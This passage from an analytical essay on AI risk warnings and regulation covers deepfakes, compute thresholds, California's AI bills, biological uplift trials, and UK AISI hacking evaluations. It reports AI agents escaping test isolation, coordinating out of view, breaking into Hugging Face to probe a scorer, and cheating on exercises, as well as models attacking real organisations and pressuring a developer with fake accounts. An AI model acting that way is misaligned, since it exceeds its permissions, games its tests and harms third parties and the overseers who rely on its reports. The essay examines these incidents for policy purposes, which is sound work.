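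Nobody paused during those six months. Google was training Gemini, its answer to GPT-4, and Musk announced his own AI company in July. Governments did respond, and in November Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety and set up an institute to test new models.

Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for a campaign against AI companies, counts the May 2023 warning among the industry's failed predictions. But the warning was a single sentence that gave no date. Someone who in May 2023 put the chance of extinction within ten years at 10 percent, spread evenly over the decade, would have given humanity about a 96 percent chance (0.9 to the power of 0.35) of surviving to December 2026. Three and a half years without extinction are therefore almost no evidence about whether that estimate was right. Jones's complaint that such warnings often come without a mechanism or evidence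 is stronger, because an official who completely accepted the May 2023 sentence would still not have known what to forbid.

### Deepfakes and the elections of 2024

Fears of AI propaganda centered on 2024, when countries with about half the world's population held elections. That January, experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked false information as the most severe global risk of the next two years. Two days before New Hampshire's primary, thousands of voters received a call in which a deepfake of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. A deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or recording, usually made with AI. Regulators fined the political consultant behind the call $6 million. They also ruled that a 1991 law on robocalls already covered AI voices, much as the SEC had applied a 1946 test to The DAO.

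Researchers who later studied AI fakes in elections found a much smaller problem than people had feared. The Alan Turing Institute in London identified 27 AI-made fakes that went viral during that summer's British, French and European Union elections, and found no clear sign that any had changed a result. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reviewed 78 election deepfakes that *Wired* had collected from around the world. Half were not meant to deceive anyone; some candidates, for example, had used AI to translate their own speeches. Kapoor and Narayanan judged that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the election-related misinformation its fact-checkers rated during the year's major votes.

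These counts cover only what researchers and fact-checkers could see, so they omit most private messages and phone calls. They also cover only the tools of 2024. In an experiment during that year's American campaign, published in *Nature* in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues had likely Trump voters talk to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris. The conversations moved them toward her by about 4 points on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of a political advertisement. The fear of 1-to-1 persuasion by machines may therefore outlast the fear of fake videos, which got far more attention in 2024.

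Some states had already passed laws. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed a law against deceptive election deepfakes, and within weeks a federal judge blocked most of it on First Amendment grounds. Like Exon's law, it restricted far more speech than was needed to prevent the harm.

### Counting operations instead of dangers

In 2023 there was no agreed test for whether an AI model was dangerous, so lawmakers worried about the most powerful models singled them out by the amount of computation used in training. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share its safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose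 model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must test it for serious dangers, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

For a language model the count is easy to estimate:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the chunks of text it learns from, each a little shorter than a word. For each parameter and token, the computer does about six operations, two to make a prediction and four to correct it. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, had 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That put it above the European threshold and below the American one.

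A threshold based on training computation has advantages for a regulator. Developers know how much computation they will use before training starts, because it determines what they will pay, and the threshold spares universities and small companies. Models had also become more capable fairly predictably as developers used more computation, a pattern that Clark and his colleagues had noticed with GPT-2. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study AI governance, argued in 2024 that the threshold works well as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look, but not as a measure of danger.

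The European threshold has become less reliable even as a filter. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that performed about as well as the best American chatbots of that spring. It used about 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula puts its training computation at 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. Developers had also begun improving models by letting them reason for longer before answering, which adds nothing to the training count. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and a company can argue that its model above the threshold doesn't pose one. These provisions make the Act easier to correct than if it relied on the number alone.

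President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. According to outside estimates, the first model known to have crossed 10^26 operations was Grok 3, which Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. Like Nevada's licensing rules for driverless cars, the American reporting duty covered almost nothing while it was in force, though in this case the products arrived a month after it ended.

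Clark warned in June 2024 that "policy is a ratchet", meaning that governments never give back a power once they have it. His warning fits statutes better than executive orders. The US executive order on AI lasted less than fifteen months, while the EU's AI Act is still in force.

### California's SB 1047

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by San Francisco state senator Scott Wiener. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down completely, hire outside auditors and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state could have sued a company that failed to take reasonable care against "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. Bengio and Musk supported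 the bill, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He argued that it could give the public a false sense of security by singling out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored how people used a system, so a large model would face strict standards even for basic tasks while a small one making critical decisions or handling sensitive data would face none. He wanted rules based on evidence of how AI systems and their abilities were developing, but said the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

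Within three months of Newsom's veto, DeepSeek's model bore out his first objection, that small models can be dangerous too. But that is a reason to cover more models, and a weak reason to let the largest go without a safety plan. His second objection, that risk depends on where people use a system, applies to harms such as unfair hiring decisions. It applies less well to the harms in SB 1047, because a person planning a biological attack could use an ordinary chatbot on an ordinary website. A year after the veto, Newsom signed a narrower disclosure law that kept the threshold of 10^26 operations.

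### Two trials of biological uplift

When Newsom asked for evidence, the best available evidence on biological weapons, the most feared danger, came from two trials published in January 2024. Both measured uplift, meaning how much better people do a harmful task with an AI system than with ordinary tools. All participants had internet access, and some were also given a chatbot.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study for the research organization RAND, tested whether chatbots helped people plan such attacks. Twelve teams of three played attackers in four scenarios, such as a doomsday cult seeking a global catastrophe. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had one of two chatbots available in summer 2023. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, and eight experts in biology and security scored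 the plans from 1 to 9 for feasibility. The teams with chatbots averaged 3.30 and the others 3.52. Chance could easily produce a difference that small (p = 0.64), and no plan was good enough to work.

With four teams on one side and eight on the other, the trial could detect only a large effect. The published statistics imply a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to about 0.8 points better, so the trial couldn't rule out a fairly substantial benefit. Who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a chatbot. An extra team of skilled chatbot users scored 5.24, the highest of all, but the researchers attributed this to its careful reading of published science. That team also skipped the group review that lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average, and with the same deduction it would not have come first.

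OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial in which people worked alone for up to five hours. The company recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave half of each group GPT-4. The biologists' version didn't refuse dangerous questions. GPT-4 raised average accuracy on a 10-point scale by 0.88 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and found neither gain statistically significant.

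That last finding depends on a statistical correction. Researchers who run many tests will find some apparent effects by luck, so they usually demand stronger evidence from each test. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, notes that critics objected to this correction because the results would have been significant without it. Marcus argued that the paper should leave readers more worried than comforted. The correction makes sense for a scientist who wants to avoid announcing a false discovery, but less sense for a safety test, where missing a real effect could be the worse mistake. OpenAI itself warned against relying on statistical significance alone.

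Both trials tested planning or finding information. Neither required laboratory work, which is probably the harder part. Walsh therefore thought the RAND team overstated its result by announcing that language models don't increase the risk of a biological attack.

### Why a null result expires

A trial showing that a drug doesn't work remains useful for years because the drug stays the same, but the chatbots in these trials were out of date soon after the results came out. Mouton and colleagues wrote that they hadn't measured how far the models were from being useful to an attacker, so the teams with chatbots might have been one or five model generations short of a real advantage.

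A null result also applies only to the conditions of the test. One of RAND's two chatbots refused so many questions that the teams using it went back to Google, so the trial partly measured the company's safeguards, which a determined user may get around. OpenAI tested GPT-4 without web browsing or data analysis tools, which its customers could already use. Evidence that a model helps people do something dangerous stays relevant longer than evidence that it doesn't, because a more capable successor will probably help them too, unless its developer adds safeguards that work.

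In 2025 RAND published a very different assessment, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which argued that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. The paper didn't repeat the 2024 trial, so it doesn't show that the trial was wrong about the chatbots of 2023. But a legislator still citing that trial in 2025 was relying on evidence about products that most people had stopped using.

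## 2025 to 2026: capability claims meet tests, incidents and new laws

Outsiders have tested AI models' hacking skills more thoroughly than any other dangerous ability. Hacking is also the area where warnings, test results and real attacks came close enough together for a regulator to compare them.

### A small network falls

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a testing body created in 2023, began by asking chatbots questions about hacking. It moved on to "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to find a weakness in a prepared system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete AISI's expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld, succeeded on them 73 percent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

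These exercises test one skill at a time, while a real attack takes many steps across many machines. AISI therefore built simulated company networks, which it calls ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human professional would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

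AISI, a government body, checked Anthropic's claim in the same month Anthropic made it, whereas an outside check of the government's claim about Tesla's automatic steering took two years. AISI's test network was small and weakly defended, with no one actively defending it, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack similar systems once it had access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against a well-defended company.

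OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon finished the same range. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that such skills are increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and working independently. If so, a ban on training models to hack would achieve little, because a company could produce a model that can hack just by making it better at programming.

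### Zero Energy

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

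*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports tests of the first kind of ability on real software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 63 percent on "Easy" challenges and 39 percent on "Hard" ones, compared with 14 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges. Both did slightly better on the "Hard" challenges than on the "Medium" ones, so the labels may be a poor guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model.

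AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, came closer to testing the second kind. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for the model to find, but this one had none that its builders knew of. The models' only instruction was to take control of the research section of a fictional company's network.

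*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models succeeded in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

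| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Route into the network | Planted by the builders | None planted |
| Defenses | Weak | Strong, with automated protection software |
| People responding to the attack | None | None |
| Best result | Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 runs | GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra, 11 of 11 completed |
| Median cost and time | Not given | GPT-6.2 Astra, $168 and 15.4 hours; GPT-6 Astra, $429 and 42.6 hours |

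GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, but that doesn't prove it always succeeds. A model that succeeds 78 percent of the time would have about a 5 percent chance of twelve successes in twelve runs (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). But the difference between 78 and 100 percent would matter little to an attacker who can try again for $168.

The conditions of the test matter more, and *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's caveats about them. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could make the models do. No security staff, human or AI, were watching for intruders. AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections because it didn't work well inside the simulation, and the machines lacked recent security updates. A configuration mistake also let the models reach protected internal machines without first breaking into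 the outer ones.

All of that made the test easier than an attack on a well-run company. Other features probably made it harder. Real intruders rely heavily on forgotten old equipment and on tricking employees, and the small, tidy test network offered neither opportunity. AISI also thought that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results. So Zero Energy gives good evidence that these models can attack a hardened network without help, but it doesn't show how likely they would be to succeed against any particular company. AISI also didn't measure how much the models help human attackers.

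AISI concluded that the results support the "Critical" rating OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra at its launch in November. This conclusion is fair for the second half of OpenAI's definition, except that the target was simulated. The first half concerns many real systems, so it is harder to establish from a test on one invented company.

### How long the advantage lasts

Testing a model alone can understate the danger, because people add software that helps it plan, remember and use tools. When the consultancy Booz Allen ranked 18 models on breaking into a live network, only Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap add-on program then closed the gap. A regulator that required a licence only for the top-ranked model would have missed most of the danger.

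Open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, raise a similar difficulty. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* summarizes an AISI analysis that found open models trail the best closed models in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten. Their safeguards are easy to remove because no company controls access to the models. If the gap holds, open models would match Mythos Preview's April 2026 hacking performance between August and November. AISI warned, however, that its measurements didn't show whether open models would repeat the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

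Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview may therefore have gained months of time, as OpenAI's decision on GPT-2 did. The extra time is more useful in this case because companies can use it to repair the flaws that such a model finds.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. The company had been testing AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, on a set of very hard hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to be cut off from the internet and usually from the other agents.

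OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents reached the internet, used one of the company's internal services as a message board and took control of servers at Hugging Face. The agents obtained a limited amount of private data, and by 19 July they also had full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data, and Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered the public models on its site, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Most of the agents were copies of a model that OpenAI had built for internal use only.

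OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what the agents had done. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

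The agents apparently attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how an automatic scorer worked. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. Agents quickly found a way to produce the right answers by cheating, but their messages and reasoning show that they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make that check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

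Nothing in the findings suggests that the agents were after power or revenge. Many of them noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and wrong, but went ahead. During the main phase, more than 90 percent of the 533 active agents joined in. An agent that breaks into a company to pass a test does the same damage as one seeking power or revenge, and far more people set tests for AI agents than would ever ask one to attack a company.

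OpenAI failed to notice some warning signs and to act on others, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Agents began leaving each other notes on 12 May and first reached the internet on 26 May. One of the company's teams noticed some of this in late May. When agent activity knocked out the internal service on 4 July, the security staff who repaired it didn't know what the other team had seen, and OpenAI resumed the tests. Someone could likewise have connected Uber's 37 earlier incidents before the death in Tempe.

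OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". It quarantined the model, delayed some training and tightened its testing environments.

The outside investigation was useful but limited. The researchers had six days on OpenAI's premises and mostly studied a single week, 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, though the researchers write that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They didn't examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, and Greenblatt (2026) adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that confirming the company's own account was out of scope. METR took no payment. The investigators depended on OpenAI's consent, whereas the NTSB can subpoena records after a fatal crash.

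### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July it announced in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. In August it found a fourth case, from January. In all four, the model was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but an outside contractor had left the connection open by mistake.

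In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's and deleted records there. An internal research model stopped its attack when it worked out that the systems were real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the situation.

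Anthropic changed its explanation between July and September. It first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning. After more tests, it concluded that the models had dismissed strong evidence that the internet was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers edited Mythos 5's records to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic wrote that it had relied too heavily on the models' own accounts of what they believed. Regulators should expect similar revisions to incident reports written within days.

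Anthropic also published how many records it searched, which is rare in this history. Its first search covered about 141,000 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet, and found the first three incidents, which covered six runs, or about one in 23,500. That rate isn't a good estimate of how often a model with open internet access will attack a stranger, because many of the 141,000 runs may have had no such access. The first search also missed the January case. A second search of 481 million records of all kinds found nothing else as bad, but most of those records had nothing to do with hacking, so dividing by 481 million would greatly understate the risk.

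In a simulated repeat of a Mythos 5-style test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. Anthropic hadn't anticipated the problem because none of its pre-release tests had combined mixed signs about whether the situation was real with an exercise that had no permitted solution. AISI reported a separate incident on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the model had been given internet access on purpose that time, so better isolation alone wouldn't have been enough.

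### Attacks outside the laboratory

All of these events took place during tests of models with their safeguards reduced or off. For months, British officials predicted that criminals would cause harm, though they could not yet see it happening. In June 2026 the intelligence agencies of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI would transform hacking within months. On 3 November Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, forecast a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers were finding and fixing far more flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that used them.

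Three weeks later the NCSC announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The rise had therefore begun about two months before Horne's speech, and the agency took that long to be sure of it. An official who had relaxed on 3 November because no harm was visible would have been wrong at the time.

*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers mostly ran software that security professionals had built to test their clients' defenses, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. These methods were nothing like Zero Energy's. The NCSC wrote that none of the weaknesses were "new or novel" and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new ability. The attacks differed from earlier ones in speed, scale, persistence and cost.

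Skeptics can fairly cite this as evidence that AI had not made hacking more dangerous in kind by the autumn of 2026, but an old method can do much more damage when it becomes cheap, as fraudulent email did. On 1 December the NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The two statements are compatible because the November one described what criminals were doing and the December one described what the best models could do.

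Japan has the clearest numbers. Its privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, counts reports from businesses of unauthorized access to their data. The commission's monthly table covers April to mid-October 2026.

| Month | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
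| 1 to 16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate rose fivefold between September and October. Businesses had filed 1,256 reports in the whole previous fiscal year, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The figure of 260 million people affected is about twice Japan's population because it counts people once per incident.

The denominator is less of a problem here than it was for internet pornography, since the number of Japanese businesses didn't change much in a month. But when a contractor loses its clients' data, the contractor and each client may all report it, so one break-in at a large supplier could produce dozens of reports. The October figures are also preliminary, and the table counts the month of the report, which may be later than the attack. On the other hand, the count leaves out banks and telecommunications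 companies, which makes it lower.

The official count doesn't show how many attackers used AI. *Double Trouble* (2026), from the news site Nippon.com, attributes many of the attacks to AI tools, while Xinhua doesn't mention AI. The timing fits the British account well, and it is hard to think of another cause that would act so quickly. Still, a legislator who quoted the 830 reports as 830 AI attacks would repeat Grassley's mistake of applying a real number to the wrong thing.

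### The outages of November

People were quick to suspect AI when a series of outages occurred in the week of 11 to 17 November 2026. Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency all had outages, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the failures.

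AI was indirectly connected to the outages. Organizations have been hurrying to repair flaws that AI has found, and hurried repairs can break things. The US director of national intelligence blamed the National Security Agency's outage on this kind of work. Horne had noted earlier in the month that developers of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. It would have been a mistake to investigate the outages as AI attacks, but also to dismiss AI altogether, because the work of defending against it can itself cause outages.

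### Biology

The evidence on biological weapons has developed more slowly. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, including filters that block dangerous biology questions, and OpenAI took a similar step in July for its ChatGPT agent. Both companies acted because they could no longer rule out that their models could help a novice make a weapon, though neither claimed proof that they could. This reversed the burden of proof that Brundage had accused OpenAI of favoring.

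Anthropic ran its own small trial, in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those with Opus 4 scored 63 percent. Like the 2024 trials, it tested planning.

The best trial since then is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 153 people with little relevant experience to do laboratory work with AI models or with the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attempted five harmless tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core series of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

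So few people finished that the trial could hardly have detected anything but an enormous effect on that measure. The individual tasks are more informative. The AI group did better on four of the five, and the closest to a clear result was in growing cells, where 69 percent of that group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the control group. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a small handicap and a large benefit.

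The trial is good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 didn't turn novices into virologists, but weak evidence about people who already have some training. No published laboratory trial of this size has tested the models of December 2026.

### New laws

Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed the stricter SB 1047. The largest developers must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and follow it, describe their safety tests when they release a model, and send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens lives. The law protects employees who raise concerns, and fines can reach $1 million per violation.

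SB 53 created the first American duty to report accidents involving frontier AI, but its definition of an accident is a poor fit for the events of 2026. Most of the categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage), and nobody died at Hugging Face. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents did get around controls, but Wijk and colleagues found that they seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people. Lawyers could argue either way about whether OpenAI had to report the largest known break-in by AI agents. NHTSA's order on driverless cars avoids this problem by requiring reports of much smaller crashes.

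New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature later amended it to resemble California's law. The act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident and creates a state office to oversee them. Illinois has since passed a law on frontier developers too.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, arguing that companies shouldn't face fifty sets of rules. Yet in 2026 his administration issued an order on screening frontier models before release. A later president could revoke that order as easily as Trump revoked Biden's order on AI.

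On 23 July, within two days of OpenAI disclosing the Hugging Face break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to throttle their models. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the bill names the incident as an example. The main accounts of the incident came out five weeks later. They suggest that OpenAI mostly had trouble noticing what its agents were doing, since it could stop the tests once it knew. A shutdown requirement is still sensible, but on these facts a duty to monitor agents and report escapes would have helped sooner.

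The European Union postponed its AI Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys. It did so largely because the technical standards that companies need weren't ready. It kept the duties for general-purpose models, which began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. The EU has therefore delayed rules on harms that officials can already observe, such as unfair hiring decisions, while keeping its timetable for the models whose dangers are harder to measure.

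California also sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November 2026, calling the attack the foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). The events of May will probably matter most. The state can point out that one of OpenAI's teams saw agents reaching the internet six weeks before the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI can answer that the people who restarted those tests didn't know this, though a court might count that against the company as well.

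## How far the signals carry over to frontier AI

In the three earlier cases, sellers made most of the promises and other people raised most of the alarms. With frontier AI, the companies selling the technology do both. Their warnings are usually capability claims, statements that a system can, or soon will, do a particular thing. Officials have to judge whether such a claim is true, and then whether the capability will cause lasting harm. The eight signals help unevenly with these judgments.

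| Signal | For frontier AI | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Harm counted against a sound denominator | Weakens | Developers hold most of the records, and the best counts come from tests |
| Count that survived hostile checking | Holds | Outsiders can check some claims in hours, though others hardly at all |
| Mechanism known from older settings | Holds for hacking, fails for new abilities | Nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do |
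| Harm grows with use | Weakens | A single user, or a single test, can do great damage |
| Who gains from the claim | Fails | A warning can also work as an advertisement |
| Harm requires the technology to work as promised | Holds | An attacker may need it to work only once |
| Activity moves elsewhere when blocked | Holds, as a guide to how long a rule will work | Similar models soon become free to download |
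| Harm can't be undone | Holds, as a reason to act early | It raises the stakes without making the claim more likely |

### Counts that developers keep

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched 481 million records for break-ins like the four it had found. A first scan flagged 9.2 million records with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. At a minute each, a person would have needed about 77 working years to review them, so using a model was reasonable. But Claude was reviewing Claude's behavior, and outsiders see only the records the company chooses to share.

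AISI, the British testing institute, has a smaller count from its own tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 percent. With so few runs, the true rate in that test could be anywhere from about 11 to 35 percent. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case, in which the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code.

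Even an exact figure would apply only to a hacking exercise with internet access turned on and safeguards turned off. Waymo's injury rate comes from ordinary taxi rides, so a regulator can use it to estimate next year's injuries on similar streets. To calculate a comparable rate for AI agents, developers would have to record how many hours their agents spend on ordinary work and agree on what counts as an incident.

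### From proofs to forecasts

The test of hostile checking is more useful for AI than it was for coin offerings or cars, because some AI claims are cheap to check. Claims can be roughly ranked by how much an outsider must spend, or take on trust, to check them.

Computer-checked proofs are the easiest AI results to verify. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google researchers, mentions AI-assisted work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids, and a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers. Both exist in a form that a computer can check step by step. Once someone has confirmed that the formal statement matches the original problem, anyone can run the checking program without having to trust the company or follow the argument. Claims about software flaws are nearly as easy to verify, because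 the software's maker can try the attack and see whether it works.

Tests by outside bodies take much more work. AISI needed five months to build its hardest network, and it can test an unreleased model only if the developer hands it over. The British government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes such testing as a way to "cut through hype and misinformation". But Paul Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without sending it to AISI, which it had never done before. METR, an American nonprofit, did test the model, but Anthropic chose who tested it.

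Developers' own reports come next, because outsiders have to take much of the reasoning on trust. In its *System Card* (2026) for the same model, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon. It also judges that the model can't yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic says it holds this view "with some uncertainty", and the experiments that would settle the matter are too dangerous to run.

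Forecasts cost nothing to make, and no one can check them until their date arrives.

Within each of these groups, it is easier to show that a model can do something than that it can't. One successful break-in proves the ability, but even a hundred failures may mean only that the testers wrote poor instructions or gave the model too few tools.

### A discovery that is hard to settle

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 agents had searched DNA data for 21 hours. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes how the agents first collected over 200,000 examples of reverse transcriptase, a type of enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. They picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20 of them. One, which the company named ART, has a long row of evenly spaced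 repeats next to the enzyme's gene. The layout resembles part of CRISPR, a bacterial defense system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

Some claims in the announcement are much harder to check than others. Any biologist with the DNA sequences can see whether the repeats exist, but finding out what they do requires laboratory work, which has barely begun. Anthropic's scientists found that an infecting virus copies the repeats into short pieces of RNA, which suggests that the repeats have a purpose. Nobody knows what that purpose is, and there is no evidence that the system edits genes.

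The dispute is about whether Claude was first and how much help it had. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, had kept drafts and analyses of the same systems on a private Claude account. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) quotes him calling Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding". Mestre doesn't accuse Anthropic of copying, and thinks it more likely that people and earlier research guided the search more than the company implied. Anthropic told *The New York Times* that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't read them.

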